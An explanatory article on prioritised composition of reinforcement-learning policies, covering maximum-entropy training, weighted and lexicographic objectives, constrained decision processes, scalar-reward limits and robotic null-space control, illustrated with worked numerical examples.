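# Prioritised composition of reinforcement-learning policies: adding a second task without giving up the return on the first

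## Two rewards and one policy: the background

Prioritised composition is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The technique combines the behaviours an agent has learned for two separate tasks into one that performs both, with the constraint that performance on the more important task hardly drops.

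*Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a robot that has learned two behaviours separately. In one environment it learned to keep clear of a U-shaped obstacle, and in another, which had no obstacle, it learned to drive to a goal. The robot is then placed in an environment with both the obstacle and the goal, where it has to do both tasks, with avoidance taking priority. The avoidance behaviour was not trained to approach the goal, and the goal-reaching behaviour was trained without obstacles, so it will drive the robot straight into this one.

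Rietz and colleagues require that the return on avoidance (roughly, the total reward it earns) be "not considerably lower" under the combined behaviour than under the best behaviour for avoidance alone. If the avoidance-only robot never hits the obstacle, the combined one should never hit it either, or so rarely that whoever set the task would not mind. The comparison is with the best achievable result, so on a slippery floor where even the avoidance-only robot sometimes scrapes the wall, the combined robot may scrape it about as often. The condition does not protect the second task, so a robot can satisfy it without ever reaching the goal.

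### States, rewards and values

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out the standard framework, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the **state** (here, where the robot is) and picks an **action** (here, a direction to move). The environment responds with a new state and a **reward**, which is a number. The robot's two tasks have the same states, actions and physics, and differ only in their rewards. The first task is avoidance, with reward r1, and the second is goal-reaching, with reward r2. Suppose that r1 is −10 for hitting the obstacle, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else.

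A **policy**, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted sum of its rewards is the reward now, plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crash on this move counts as −10 and a crash two moves later as −8.1. Chance may affect what happens, so a policy is judged by the expected value of this sum, called its **return**. J1 and J2 are a policy's returns on the two tasks.

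The **action value**, or Q-function, applies the same idea to a single decision. Q1(s, a) is the expected first-task return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. If the robot is one move away from the wall, driving on has an action value of −10 and turning aside has 0, provided the policy incurs no penalties afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, defines the **advantage** of an action as its action value minus the value of the state, which is the policy's average return from that state. If the policy turns aside nine times in ten, the state has a value of −1, so turning aside has an advantage of +1 and driving on has one of −9.

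In open space, by contrast, every direction has a first-task action value of 0 and an advantage of 0 for a policy that never crashes. The robot can go any way without affecting avoidance, so prioritised composition lets the second task choose the direction.

### Policies that keep many actions alive

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent no reason to preserve the slack. Where several actions tie, a policy that always goes north is as good as one that picks at random, and training may settle on either. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning breaks the tie in favour of variety. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

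r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)),

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state: zero if the policy always takes the same action, and largest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature α fixes how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective comes back. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, built a learning algorithm, soft Q-learning, on the form that the best policy then takes:

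π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

The Q in this formula is a "soft" action value, which counts the entropy of later steps along with their reward. An agent trained this way therefore seeks out states in which it will still have choices. If we ignore that later entropy, the robot at the wall is about 1/22,000 as likely to drive on as to turn aside when α = 1, and about 14 per cent as likely when α = 5. In the open, all directions are equally likely at any temperature.

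Haarnoja and colleagues describe maximum-entropy policies as trying to learn "all of the ways of performing the task" instead of the single best way. This makes them suitable for adding a second task, and Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) chose maximum-entropy training in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* because the more near-optimal actions are found in training on the first task, the more options remain for the second. In principle, an ordinary Q-function also gives equal values to equally good actions. But an agent that always veers left around the obstacle gathers little experience of veering right, so its estimate for the right-hand route may be very unreliable when the goal lies on that side.

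The entropy term can reduce the return, sometimes severely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which half of the first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions earn a reward of +1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can act precisely should go to the good state. With α = 1, though, the soft value of the good state is about −0.6 and that of the bad state is about −0.3, because the agent can act randomly in the bad state without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go to the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation, which does not optimise for entropy in this way, learned to go to the good one. The two algorithms differed in the same way on a simulated quadrotor with realistic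 dynamics. The paper also proves that the error can persist at convergence, so longer training may not fix it.

This matters for the condition that the return on the first task be "not considerably lower". If the baseline is a maximum-entropy policy and the first task demands precision, the baseline's return may be lower than what the robot could have achieved.

### Pursuing both tasks at once

The most common way to combine two tasks is to add their rewards or take a weighted average, b·r1 + (1 − b)·r2. Rietz and colleagues call this "AND" composition, since the agent pursues both tasks at once. One can train a policy on the combined reward from scratch, but each combination needs its own training run, and ten tasks already allow more than a thousand combinations. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) instead trained one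 maximum-entropy policy per task and averaged the Q-functions afterwards. Since the policy is an exponential of Q, averaging the Q-functions is equivalent to multiplying the policies (and taking a root), so an action remains likely only if both policies give it a reasonable probability. Haarnoja and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far their choices disagree. This divergence is infinite for two deterministic policies that differ, whereas broad policies overlap, which is a second reason to train policies that give many actions some probability.

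One test used a robot arm that had learned separately to stack Lego blocks and to avoid an obstacle. Over ten attempts each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, while the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in 30 per cent of attempts. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. This is an impressive result, but the tasks were partly aligned, since the avoidance reward also encouraged the arm to move towards the target block. The theory about overlap also seems to predict worse results than those found in practice. In a simulated task of pushing a cylinder to a corner, Q-functions from an algorithm with deterministic policies combined about as well as the maximum-entropy ones, and better for one of the three targets.

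Averaging Q-functions works poorly when the tasks conflict. Each Q-function is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that task from the next step on, so their average overestimates what any single policy can achieve. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, demonstrated this on a grid where one task rewards being on the left and the other rewards being on the right. The averaged policy commits to neither side. In a subtler case, two places each give a reward of 1 for one task and nothing for the other, and a third place gives 0.75 for both. With equal weights, the third place is best (0.75 against 0.5), but the averaged policy tends to miss it because neither original policy was heading there. Hunt and colleagues addressed the problem by learning a correction term for the future disagreement between the policies. In principle,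 subtracting this term from the average recovers the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

But the best policy for a weighted sum will still accept less of one reward to get enough of the other. Rietz and colleagues point out that even with weights of 0.9 on avoidance and 0.1 on the goal, the robot may drive into the obstacle if the goal reward is large enough.

Recent work on language models makes the same point from the other direction, by showing how well one can now reproduce the trade. Developers commonly finish a language model with reinforcement learning on some reward, such as the correctness of its answers, and have to repeat the training when the reward changes. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the outcome of such training from models that have already been trained on other rewards. All the models start from one reference model π_ref, and a penalty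 of strength β discourages them from drifting away from it. The ideal policy for a reward r is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which is the exponential form from above with the reference model's habits in place of an even spread. Taking logarithms gives

log π − log π_ref = r/β + a constant for each prompt.

So if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the new policy's shift in log-probabilities from the reference model is the same weighted sum of the old policies' shifts, and no further training is needed. PoEM applies this sum token by token as it generates text. If the weights aren't supplied, it estimates them by regression on a small set of scored answers.

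The derivation assumes that every model is exactly optimal for its reward and that all of them share the same reference model and the same β. It also applies to whole answers, which composing token by token only approximates. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method still works well. On mathematics problems, they mixed a model trained for correct answers with one trained on response length, and compared the mixtures with models trained directly on the weighted reward. Accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points and average length by at most 15 tokens, while the best single model could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The match was looser for models trained offline, on fixed pairs of responses. Their mixtures matched the reward gain fairly well, but behaved more like the trained target than the reference model did in only 13 of 32 cases. Most of the models tested had only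 0.6 billion parameters, and how the method scales is an open question.

This is close to ideal for someone who wants a weighted sum, but it doesn't help someone who wants to protect correctness. If training on the weighted reward would have lost some correct answers for the sake of length, an accurate prediction of the result will lose them too.

### Taking turns

The other familiar approach is to switch between policies, which Rietz and colleagues call "XOR" and trace to Precup, Sutton and Singh's *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*. An option is a policy with a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it ends. While an option runs, it alone determines the actions. The robot could have a goal-reaching option for open ground and an avoidance option that takes over near the obstacle.

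With switching, the designer doesn't have to blend values, and each policy acts just as it did in training. But only one task influences the action at a time. For example, near the obstacle there may be five safe moves, two of which lead round it towards the goal, but the avoidance policy picks among the five without regard to the goal.

Hunt and colleagues' experiments include generalised policy improvement, a more refined method related to switching. For each action, it calculates the return each old policy would earn on the new combined reward, keeps the highest, and bases its choice of action on these values. The resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on the combined reward as any of the old policies alone. It did well on the left-right grid, where the agent has to choose between the tasks, but when the tasks were "left" and "up", it did not consistently use the diagonal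 moves that serve both.

### Putting one task first

Under a priority, the first task rules actions out and the second chooses among those that remain. The remaining ones are the **allowed actions**, which Rietz and colleagues call the action indifference space: the actions that are, for the first task, as good as the best or close enough to it. On open ground the robot may go any way it likes, so it heads for the goal. Beside the wall only the moves that avoid a collision are left, and no goal reward, however large, can buy back a forbidden one. The second task still has a say at every step, which it lacks under switching. (It may not get very far. Without further training, the combined robot can end up stuck inside the U.)

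The parts do not have to be learned separately. One could state the priority as a constraint and train a single policy from scratch, and Rietz and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that earlier methods for ranked rewards did learn a single policy. One of their arguments for separate parts is that experience collected while learning to reach the goal remains usable after the obstacle appears. They retrained the goal-reaching part from such recordings without any new interaction with the environment. The design is also modular, so a new goal requires only a new second part, and the avoidance part stays the same. These two arguments are weaker if the pair of tasks is fixed and neither part will be reused.

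A third argument, that one can inspect the parts, holds even then. Rietz and colleagues plotted the allowed actions for a robot at a chosen position near the obstacle and could see, before the robot moved, that the plot excluded moves leading to a collision. With a monolithic policy, one would have to infer this by watching the robot drive. But the plot depends on the learned Q1. If that estimate is wrong about some corner of the obstacle, the plot can show a dangerous move as allowed, and the robot may take it.

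## The constraint on the combined objective

To check that the return on avoidance is "not considerably lower", one needs a number. Write J1* for the highest first-task return that any policy can achieve, and let the **total allowance** δ be how much of it one is willing to give up. The target of prioritised composition is then to

maximise J2(π) over all policies π with J1(π) ≥ J1* − δ.

The constraint rules out any policy whose first-task return J1 is below J1* − δ, however high its second-task return J2. Among the policies that satisfy the constraint, only J2 counts, so a policy that gives up the full δ of first-task return for a slightly higher J2 is preferred to one that gives up none. Whoever sets δ should therefore expect to lose that much first-task return.

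With more than two tasks, the same step repeats. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from the set Π0 of all policies and keep those whose first-task return is within δ1 of the best:

Π1 = {π in Π0 : (max of J1 over Π0) − J1(π) ≤ δ1}.

From Π1 they keep the policies whose second-task return is within δ2 of the best in Π1, which gives Π2, and so on for each lower task. Rietz and colleagues (2023) use the same nested sets, with the numbering shifted by one. With two tasks and δ2 = 0, Π2 is exactly the set of solutions to the problem above. Each lower task's return is compared only with the best return among the surviving policies, so the robot doesn't have to reach the goal as fast as it would by driving through the obstacle. This also means that no set can be empty, since the best policy at each stage always survives.

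Setting every allowance to zero gives strict **lexicographic order**, in which the return on a lower-priority task matters only between policies that tie on every task above it. Returns (J1, J2) of (10, 0) then beat (9.99, 1,000,000). *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) describes the same zero-allowance procedure, which searches for the best policies on each task among the best policies on the task above it.

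Strict order can leave the second task with almost no return. Suppose a robot chooses how far, x, to stray from the safest line, and its returns are J1 = 10 − x² on the first task and J2 = x on the second. Under strict order it must choose x = 0, although x = 0.1 would lower J1 by only 0.01. If the constraint lets J1 fall by up to δ = 0.01, the robot can choose x = 0.1.

### Three routes and a coin

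Suppose the robot chooses one of three routes at the start of each run, and the route determines both returns. Route A stays far from both the wall and the goal. Route D brushes the wall and makes some progress towards the goal. Route E goes straight through. The last three columns give the weighted sum J1 + λJ2 for three values of λ.

| Route | J1 | J2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
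| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| E | 0 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Strict ordering selects A. Someone willing to give up a tenth of the first task's return for some return on the second might want D, but no value of λ gives D the highest weighted sum. D beats A only if 9 + 4λ exceeds 10, which requires λ above 0.25, and beats E only if 9 + 4λ exceeds 50λ, which requires λ below about 0.196. A has the highest weighted sum when λ is below 0.2, and E does when it is above.

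With δ = 1 the constraint is J1 ≥ 9, and D is the best of the three routes. But the target is defined over all policies, including ones that randomise. A robot that chooses at random before each run, taking E with probability 0.1 and A with probability 0.9, has an average J1 of 9 and an average J2 of 5. It meets the constraint, as D does, and earns more on the second task, so it is the solution to the problem as stated.

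It also fails the first task completely in one run out of ten, whereas D loses a tenth of the return in every run. This may be acceptable if the first task is to avoid scratching the robot's paint, but if the task is to avoid hitting people, the constraint should not have been on the average return.

One remedy is to forbid randomised policies. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that randomised decisions are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, because they make the system less accountable and harder to explain. But the best deterministic policy may be far worse than the best randomised one. It may also be hard to find, because with several constraints at fixed levels, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets them all is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance. A constraint relative to J1* at least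 avoids the feasibility question, since the best policy for the first task always satisfies it. The other remedy is to limit the loss in each state instead of on average, as Rietz and colleagues do in 2023. In this example, a per-step allowance of 1 would rule out E and leave the robot with D.

### What a fixed weight does

The coin also shows why finding the right weight doesn't help. At λ = 0.2, A and E both score 10, and so does every mixture of the two. The mixture that solves the constrained problem is among the best policies for this weight, but so is going through the wall every time. Training on the weighted reward therefore doesn't favour either.

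Szepesvári shows that the difficulty is general. For any single reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, then even with the ideal weight, some policy other than the one we want must also maximise the weighted reward.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the unwanted maximisers are useless. A robot has to monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each and otherwise as much time as possible in a middle area between them. From the middle it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. If it chooses every move with a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets the requirement. But a deterministic policy that goes left from the middle does so every time, so the robot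 never reaches the region on the right. If the weights on the regions differ, the best policy visits only the region with the higher weight. If they are equal, going left every time is as good as alternating.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues change the weights while the robot runs, raising the weight of whichever region it has neglected. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) also assumes that a fixed penalty weight usually cannot enforce such requirements.

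The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the units of the second reward. At λ = 0.1, the robot chooses A. Recording progress towards the goal in decimetres instead of metres multiplies r2 by ten. Route E's J2 then becomes 500, its weighted sum becomes 50, and the robot drives through the wall, although the wall and the goal are unchanged. The weight would have to fall to 0.01 to restore the old behaviour.

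The constraint doesn't have this problem. Multiplying r2 by any positive number doesn't change J1 ≥ 9 or the ranking of the policies that satisfy it. Rietz and colleagues give this insensitivity to reward scale as an advantage of lexicographic problems. Once there is an allowance, though, the scale of r1 does matter. If r1 is multiplied by ten, δ = 1 permits the loss of a hundredth of the return instead of a tenth. Stating the allowance as a proportion of J1* would avoid this, at least where J1* is positive.

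### A weight that varies with the state

Rietz and colleagues' 2022 proposal keeps the sum but lets the weight vary. They describe the combined task as

r(s, a) = r1(s, a) + w(s, a) · r2(s, a),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is small wherever the second task would considerably worsen the first task's return in the long run. In open space w can be 1 for every direction. Next to the wall it should be close to 0 for driving on.

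The words "in the long run" make this an unusual reward. Suppose that a robot stepping onto a patch of ice will slide into the wall two moves later. The reward r1 for that step is 0, the same as for any safe move. Only the action value Q1, which is −8.1 with γ = 0.9, reflects the danger. So w has to be computed from Q1, and the first task has to be solved before the combined reward can be defined, whereas a designer normally writes down the reward before training finds the values. Moving the ice also changes the combined reward, even if r1 and r2 stay the same. Rietz and colleagues accordingly call the combined task "only indirectly defined", by the constraint on the first task's return.

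A second problem with taking the formula literally is that a weight of zero removes the second task's reward for an action but doesn't prohibit the action. Suppose that hitting the wall gives a reward of −10 but no longer ends the run, and that the goal, which gives 100, is one step beyond it. At the goal there is nothing left to hit, so w = 1. Driving through the wall then has a value of −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and an agent that maximises the combined reward will do it whenever the way round is long enough. The weight removes the second task's reward at the moment of the crash, but the reward at the goal still counts in full. The method in the 2022 paper avoids this problem because it applies w to the second task's Q-function, which includes those later rewards.

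The 2023 paper replaces the weight with an outright ban. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the first task permits the action and 0 if it doesn't. The combined reward is

r(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + r2(s, a).

For a permitted action, c = 1 and ln c = 0, so the reward is just r2. For a forbidden action, c = 0 and ln c is −∞ (strictly, in the limit), so no later reward can offset it. The maximum-entropy policy is exponential in the action value, so it gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero. The reward r1 affects the result only through c. As the constrained target requires, the agent therefore doesn't favour permitted actions that are better for the first task over other permitted actions.

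### Can one reward express a priority?

Rietz and colleagues present this reward as the first demonstration that lexicographic problems can be "scalarized", or turned into problems with a single numerical reward. The question matters beyond robotics because of the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected sum of one number captures everything we mean by goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to specify exactly which requirements goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that under a simple condition lexicographic preferences have no scalar reward.

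Their proof builds on expected utility theory, which concerns preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences satisfy four axioms, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if gamble p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a numerical representation, but each outcome may need a list of numbers, compared lexicographically.

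Under Shakerinava and colleagues' Safety First condition, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Suppose that outcome is hitting a pedestrian, and that reaching the goal is better than standing still. Reaching the goal with any chance of hitting a pedestrian, even one in a billion, is then worse than standing still. No mixture of reaching the goal and hitting a pedestrian is exactly as good as standing still, so continuity fails. Two numbers are then enough, the first for the probability of disaster and the second for everything else.

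A single finite penalty can't replace the constraint. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is M, a probability p of hitting one lowers the expected return by pM, so any gain g outweighs the risk when p is below g/M. Raising M lowers the acceptable risk, but only an infinite penalty reduces it to zero. With an infinite penalty, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian and one with a 50 per cent chance both have an expected return of −∞, so maximising expected return no longer favours the safer one.

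Much of the apparent conflict arises because the theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* is about real-valued rewards, while the reward in the 2023 paper contains −∞, which isn't a real number. The infinite penalty separates permitted from forbidden actions but doesn't rank the forbidden ones. This is acceptable in Rietz and colleagues' method because the policy never takes a forbidden action.

The two rewards also differ in whether they depend on the environment. Shakerinava and colleagues want rewards that someone can attach to events without knowing the environment, so that "hitting a pedestrian" has the same reward on every street. The indicator c depends on a learned Q1, and therefore on the discount factor, the ice and the position of the walls. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

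Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two standards. The weaker requires only that the desired policy be optimal for the reward. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can meet it. For example, a reward of 1 for route D and 0 for the others makes D optimal, but choosing that reward requires knowing beforehand that D is the desired route. The stronger standard requires the reward to rank all policies in the desired order. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can do this only if a fixed weighted sum of the individual rewards gives the same order. A scalar reward therefore cannot express strict lexicographic order if at least two of the rewards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. Apart from a few degenerate cases, it also cannot express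 maximising J2 subject to a minimum for J1.

They prefer the stronger standard because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. This is a good reason to distrust the −∞ reward for training from scratch, since a robot that hit the wall less often than before would get no higher return. Rietz and colleagues instead first learn Q1 from r1, which does distinguish bad policies from worse ones, and then remove the forbidden actions before training the second task. Their scalar reward exists, but a designer couldn't have written it down at the start because it depends on the solution to the first task.

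### The weight that would work

For strict order in a finite problem, there is also an ordinary scalar reward that yields the right policy: r1 + λr2 with a small enough λ. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Let g be the gap in J1 between the best of these and the next best value, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest J2. If λ is less than g/R, then switching to a policy with a lower J1 costs at least g and gains at most λR, which is less than g. The second task can then only break ties. In the example, g = 1 and R = 50, so any λ below 0.02 is safe. (In fact anything below 0.2 works, but the simple bound can't show that.)

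This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the small weight gives the correct best policy but not the correct ranking of all policies. By mixing the three routes, the robot can achieve returns of (5.001, 24.5) or (5, 24.9). The first pair ranks higher under the strict order, but with λ = 0.02 the second has the higher weighted sum, 5.498 against 5.491.

Nobody knows g in advance, though. It is the difference between the best and second-best achievable first-task returns, so calculating it would require solving the first task and then finding the second-best return. It also depends on how the environment responds to actions, which a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover. Skalse and colleagues face a similar problem. Their proof that one of their algorithms reaches strict lexicographic order requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the values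 of any two actions, a limit that "can in general not be determined a priori". *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a penalty weight above which every solution meets the constraints, but the formula contains the optimal value of the problem being solved.

If λ is very small and the value functions are learned, the second task's contribution may be smaller than the estimation error in the first task's value function. The robot will then choose more or less at random between actions that are tied on the first task.

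With continuous actions, there may be no safe weight. In the earlier example with J1 = 10 − x² and J2 = x, the weighted sum is highest at x = λ/2, so any positive weight, however small, moves the robot off the safest line.

### Fixed levels and relative levels

A **constrained Markov decision process** maximises one return while keeping the others at or above fixed levels θ. With two tasks, the target at the start of this section is such a problem, with θ = J1* − δ. The designer usually chooses θ directly in a constrained problem, but here it depends on the return achievable on the first task.

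*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced lexicographic problems with relative allowances. One of its examples is a driver who cares about both travel time and the effort of driving manually. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) also uses travel time to explain how a relative limit differs from a fixed one. A fixed limit might be 30 minutes, and a relative limit might be 20% more than the fastest possible time. If the fastest journey takes 40 minutes, the fixed limit is impossible to meet, while the relative limit allows 48 minutes. If the fastest journey takes 10 minutes, the fixed limit allows three times as long as necessary, while the relative limit allows 12 minutes.

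A fixed level is the better choice if the number has an independent meaning, such as a legal limit or a train's departure time. A relative level suits a designer who wants the robot to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe that is, a case Skalse and colleagues give as a reason for lexicographic methods. The weakness of a relative level is that J1* is in practice the best return found in training, so poor training on the first task lowers the required level.

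One of Skalse and colleagues' own tests gives an example of this. A simulated car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. Every algorithm incurred about the same collision cost as a car acting at random, but still learned to collect more of the reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" here by optimising the second objective, which is a generous description given that the car kept colliding. The methods with fixed constraints avoided no more collisions, but with a fixed level the designer could at least have seen that the car was not meeting it.

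The constraints in a constrained process also have no order. This makes no difference with two tasks, because there is only one constraint. Rietz and colleagues consider three tasks, which reward moving left, moving right (r2 = −r1) and moving up, in that order. If a designer demands substantial progress both left and right, no policy satisfies both demands, and the constrained problem does not determine which one to drop. The nested sets resolve the conflict by having the robot satisfy the first task, do what it can for the second among the policies that remain, and then turn to the third.

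Tercan and Prabhu describe how to get an ordered solution from constrained problems when the levels are fixed. One first checks whether the most important constraint can be met, then adds the next, and continues until the constraints can't all be met together. With K objectives, this can mean solving about K constrained problems.

A constraint can also change the form of the best policy. In an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions, some best policy is always **stationary** (its choice depends only on the current state), deterministic, and best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same holds under strict lexicographic order if the discount factors are below 1. In a constrained process, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the robot tends to start.

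They trace the difference to another of the four axioms, independence, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses the preference between them. Strict order breaks only continuity, but constrained problems break both. In the example of the three routes, the constraint J1 ≥ 9 makes D better than E, which violates it. If the robot takes A on nine runs in ten and D or E on the other, the returns are (9.9, 0.4) with D and (9, 5) with E. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with E is now preferred because it has the higher J2. The preference reverses because the first-task return on A is far enough above 9 to offset the shortfall on E.

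*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches the related conclusion that constrained Markov decision processes belong to a wider class of problems that, in general, cannot be formulated using a reward that depends only on state and action.

A two-state example from Szepesvári shows that the best policy under a fixed constraint can depend on how often the robot starts in each state. On the left, the robot can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the second task and −1 on the first. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. For simplicity, let γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. If the robot starts on the left with probability β and moves right from there with probability q, then J1 = 1 − β − βq and J2 = 1 − β + βq. To maximise J2 subject to J1 ≥ 0, a robot on the left should always move if half of its runs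 start there, move a third of the time if three quarters do, and never move if they all do. The answer changes because the runs that start on the right offset the losses on the first task, and there are fewer of them as β grows.

A relative level removes this dependence only if the allowance is zero. Here J1* is 1 − β, which the robot achieves by staying put, so the constraint becomes βq ≤ δ. With δ = 0.25, the robot should always move if a quarter of its runs start on the left, move half the time if half of them do, and move a quarter of the time if they all do. With δ = 0, it should stay put however often it starts on the left.

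## Null-space control: the robotics method behind the idea

Since the 1980s, roboticists have used null-space control to enforce strict priorities between tasks. The method applies these priorities only to a robot's motion at a single moment, not to a return. Rietz and colleagues proposed prioritised composition as its counterpart for reinforcement learning.

The method relies on redundancy. You can swing your elbow while keeping a fingertip on a table, because the arm has more joints than the fingertip's position requires. De Luca stresses in the lecture slides *Robots with kinematic redundancy* that redundancy depends on the task. A flat arm with three joints has one spare joint if it only has to place its tip at a point in the plane, but none if the tip must also point in a given direction. A six-joint welding robot has one to spare because the weld doesn't depend on how the gun is rolled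 about its own axis. A second task can use this spare motion without disturbing the first.

### The projector

Let q be the list of joint positions and x whatever the first task controls, such as the position of the hand. The **task Jacobian** J is the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of x:

ẋ = J q̇,

where the dot means "rate of change". (The plain letter J is the Jacobian; J1 and J2 are still returns.) J depends on the robot's posture, so the controller recalculates it as the robot moves.

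With a redundant robot, many joint velocities give the same ẋ. The **pseudoinverse** J⁺ picks the smallest of them, q̇ = J⁺ẋ. If the rows of J are independent, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹. The joint velocities that leave x still, those with Jq̇ = 0, form the **null space** of J. The **null-space projector**

P = I − J⁺J

converts any joint velocity into the nearest one in the null space. Jia, in *Tutorial on Robotic Manipulator Control*, gives the one-line proof that the result leaves x alone: JP = J − JJ⁺J = J − J = 0. The full command is then J⁺ẋ + Pv, where v is the joint velocity that would suit the second task.

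The smallest case has two sliding joints on one rail, the second mounted on the first, so that x = q1 + q2. Then J = [1 1], J⁺ is the column (0.5, 0.5), and

P = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

Suppose x has to stay still and the second task's command is (1, 0), which would move the lower slide forward and carry the upper one with it. The projector turns this into (0.5, −0.5), so the lower slide moves forward at half speed, the upper one moves back equally fast, and x stays still. If the first task instead requires ẋ = 2, the total command is (1, 1) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 0.5), which still adds up to 2. A second-task command of (1000, 0) becomes (500, −500), which also adds nothing to ẋ, so protecting the first task doesn't require finding a small enough weight for the second.

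### From two tasks to a stack

Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa (1987), in *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators*, divided a robot's job into subtasks in order of priority and used the redundancy left by the higher ones to perform the lower ones. (The idea is a little older. The Japanese robotics site Robogaku lists a 1983 paper by the same three researchers on "tasks with priority".)

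Simply projecting the second command is safe but can waste some of the freedom. Suppose the second task is to move the lower slide, y = q1, at speed 1 while x stays still. Projection gives it a speed of only 0.5, although (1, −1) would satisfy both tasks in full. The task-priority formula that De Luca derives does find this command. With G for the second task's Jacobian, it is

q̇ = J⁺ẋ + (GP)⁺(ẏ − GJ⁺ẋ).

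The last bracket is the second-task velocity that the first task's motion leaves missing. GP describes how y responds to the free motions alone, and its pseudoinverse gives the smallest free motion that supplies the missing velocity. Here G = [1 0], so GP = [0.5 −0.5] and (GP)⁺ is the column (1, −1).

When the two tasks are nearly the same, the second can require very high joint speeds. If y = q1 + 0.99·q2, the only way to get ẏ = 1 while keeping x still is to use joint speeds of (100, −100), which may be far beyond what the motors can do. De Luca's remedy is to damp the pseudoinverse, which lowers joint speeds but introduces some error. Adding 0.01 to the quantity that the pseudoinverse divides by reduces the joint speeds to about 0.5 and ẏ to about 0.005. The second task then makes almost no progress, but x still doesn't move. If the two tasks had equal priority, damping would introduce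 errors into both.

Siciliano and Slotine (1991), in *A general framework for managing multiple tasks in highly redundant robotic systems*, extended the scheme to longer stacks of tasks. Their recursion adds tasks in order of priority, correcting the command for each new task using only motions that don't disturb the higher-priority ones. Each task leaves less freedom of motion for the next. A seven-joint arm that holds its hand at a point has four dimensions of motion left, and one if it also holds the hand's orientation. A third, one-dimensional task would use that last dimension, leaving none for a fourth.

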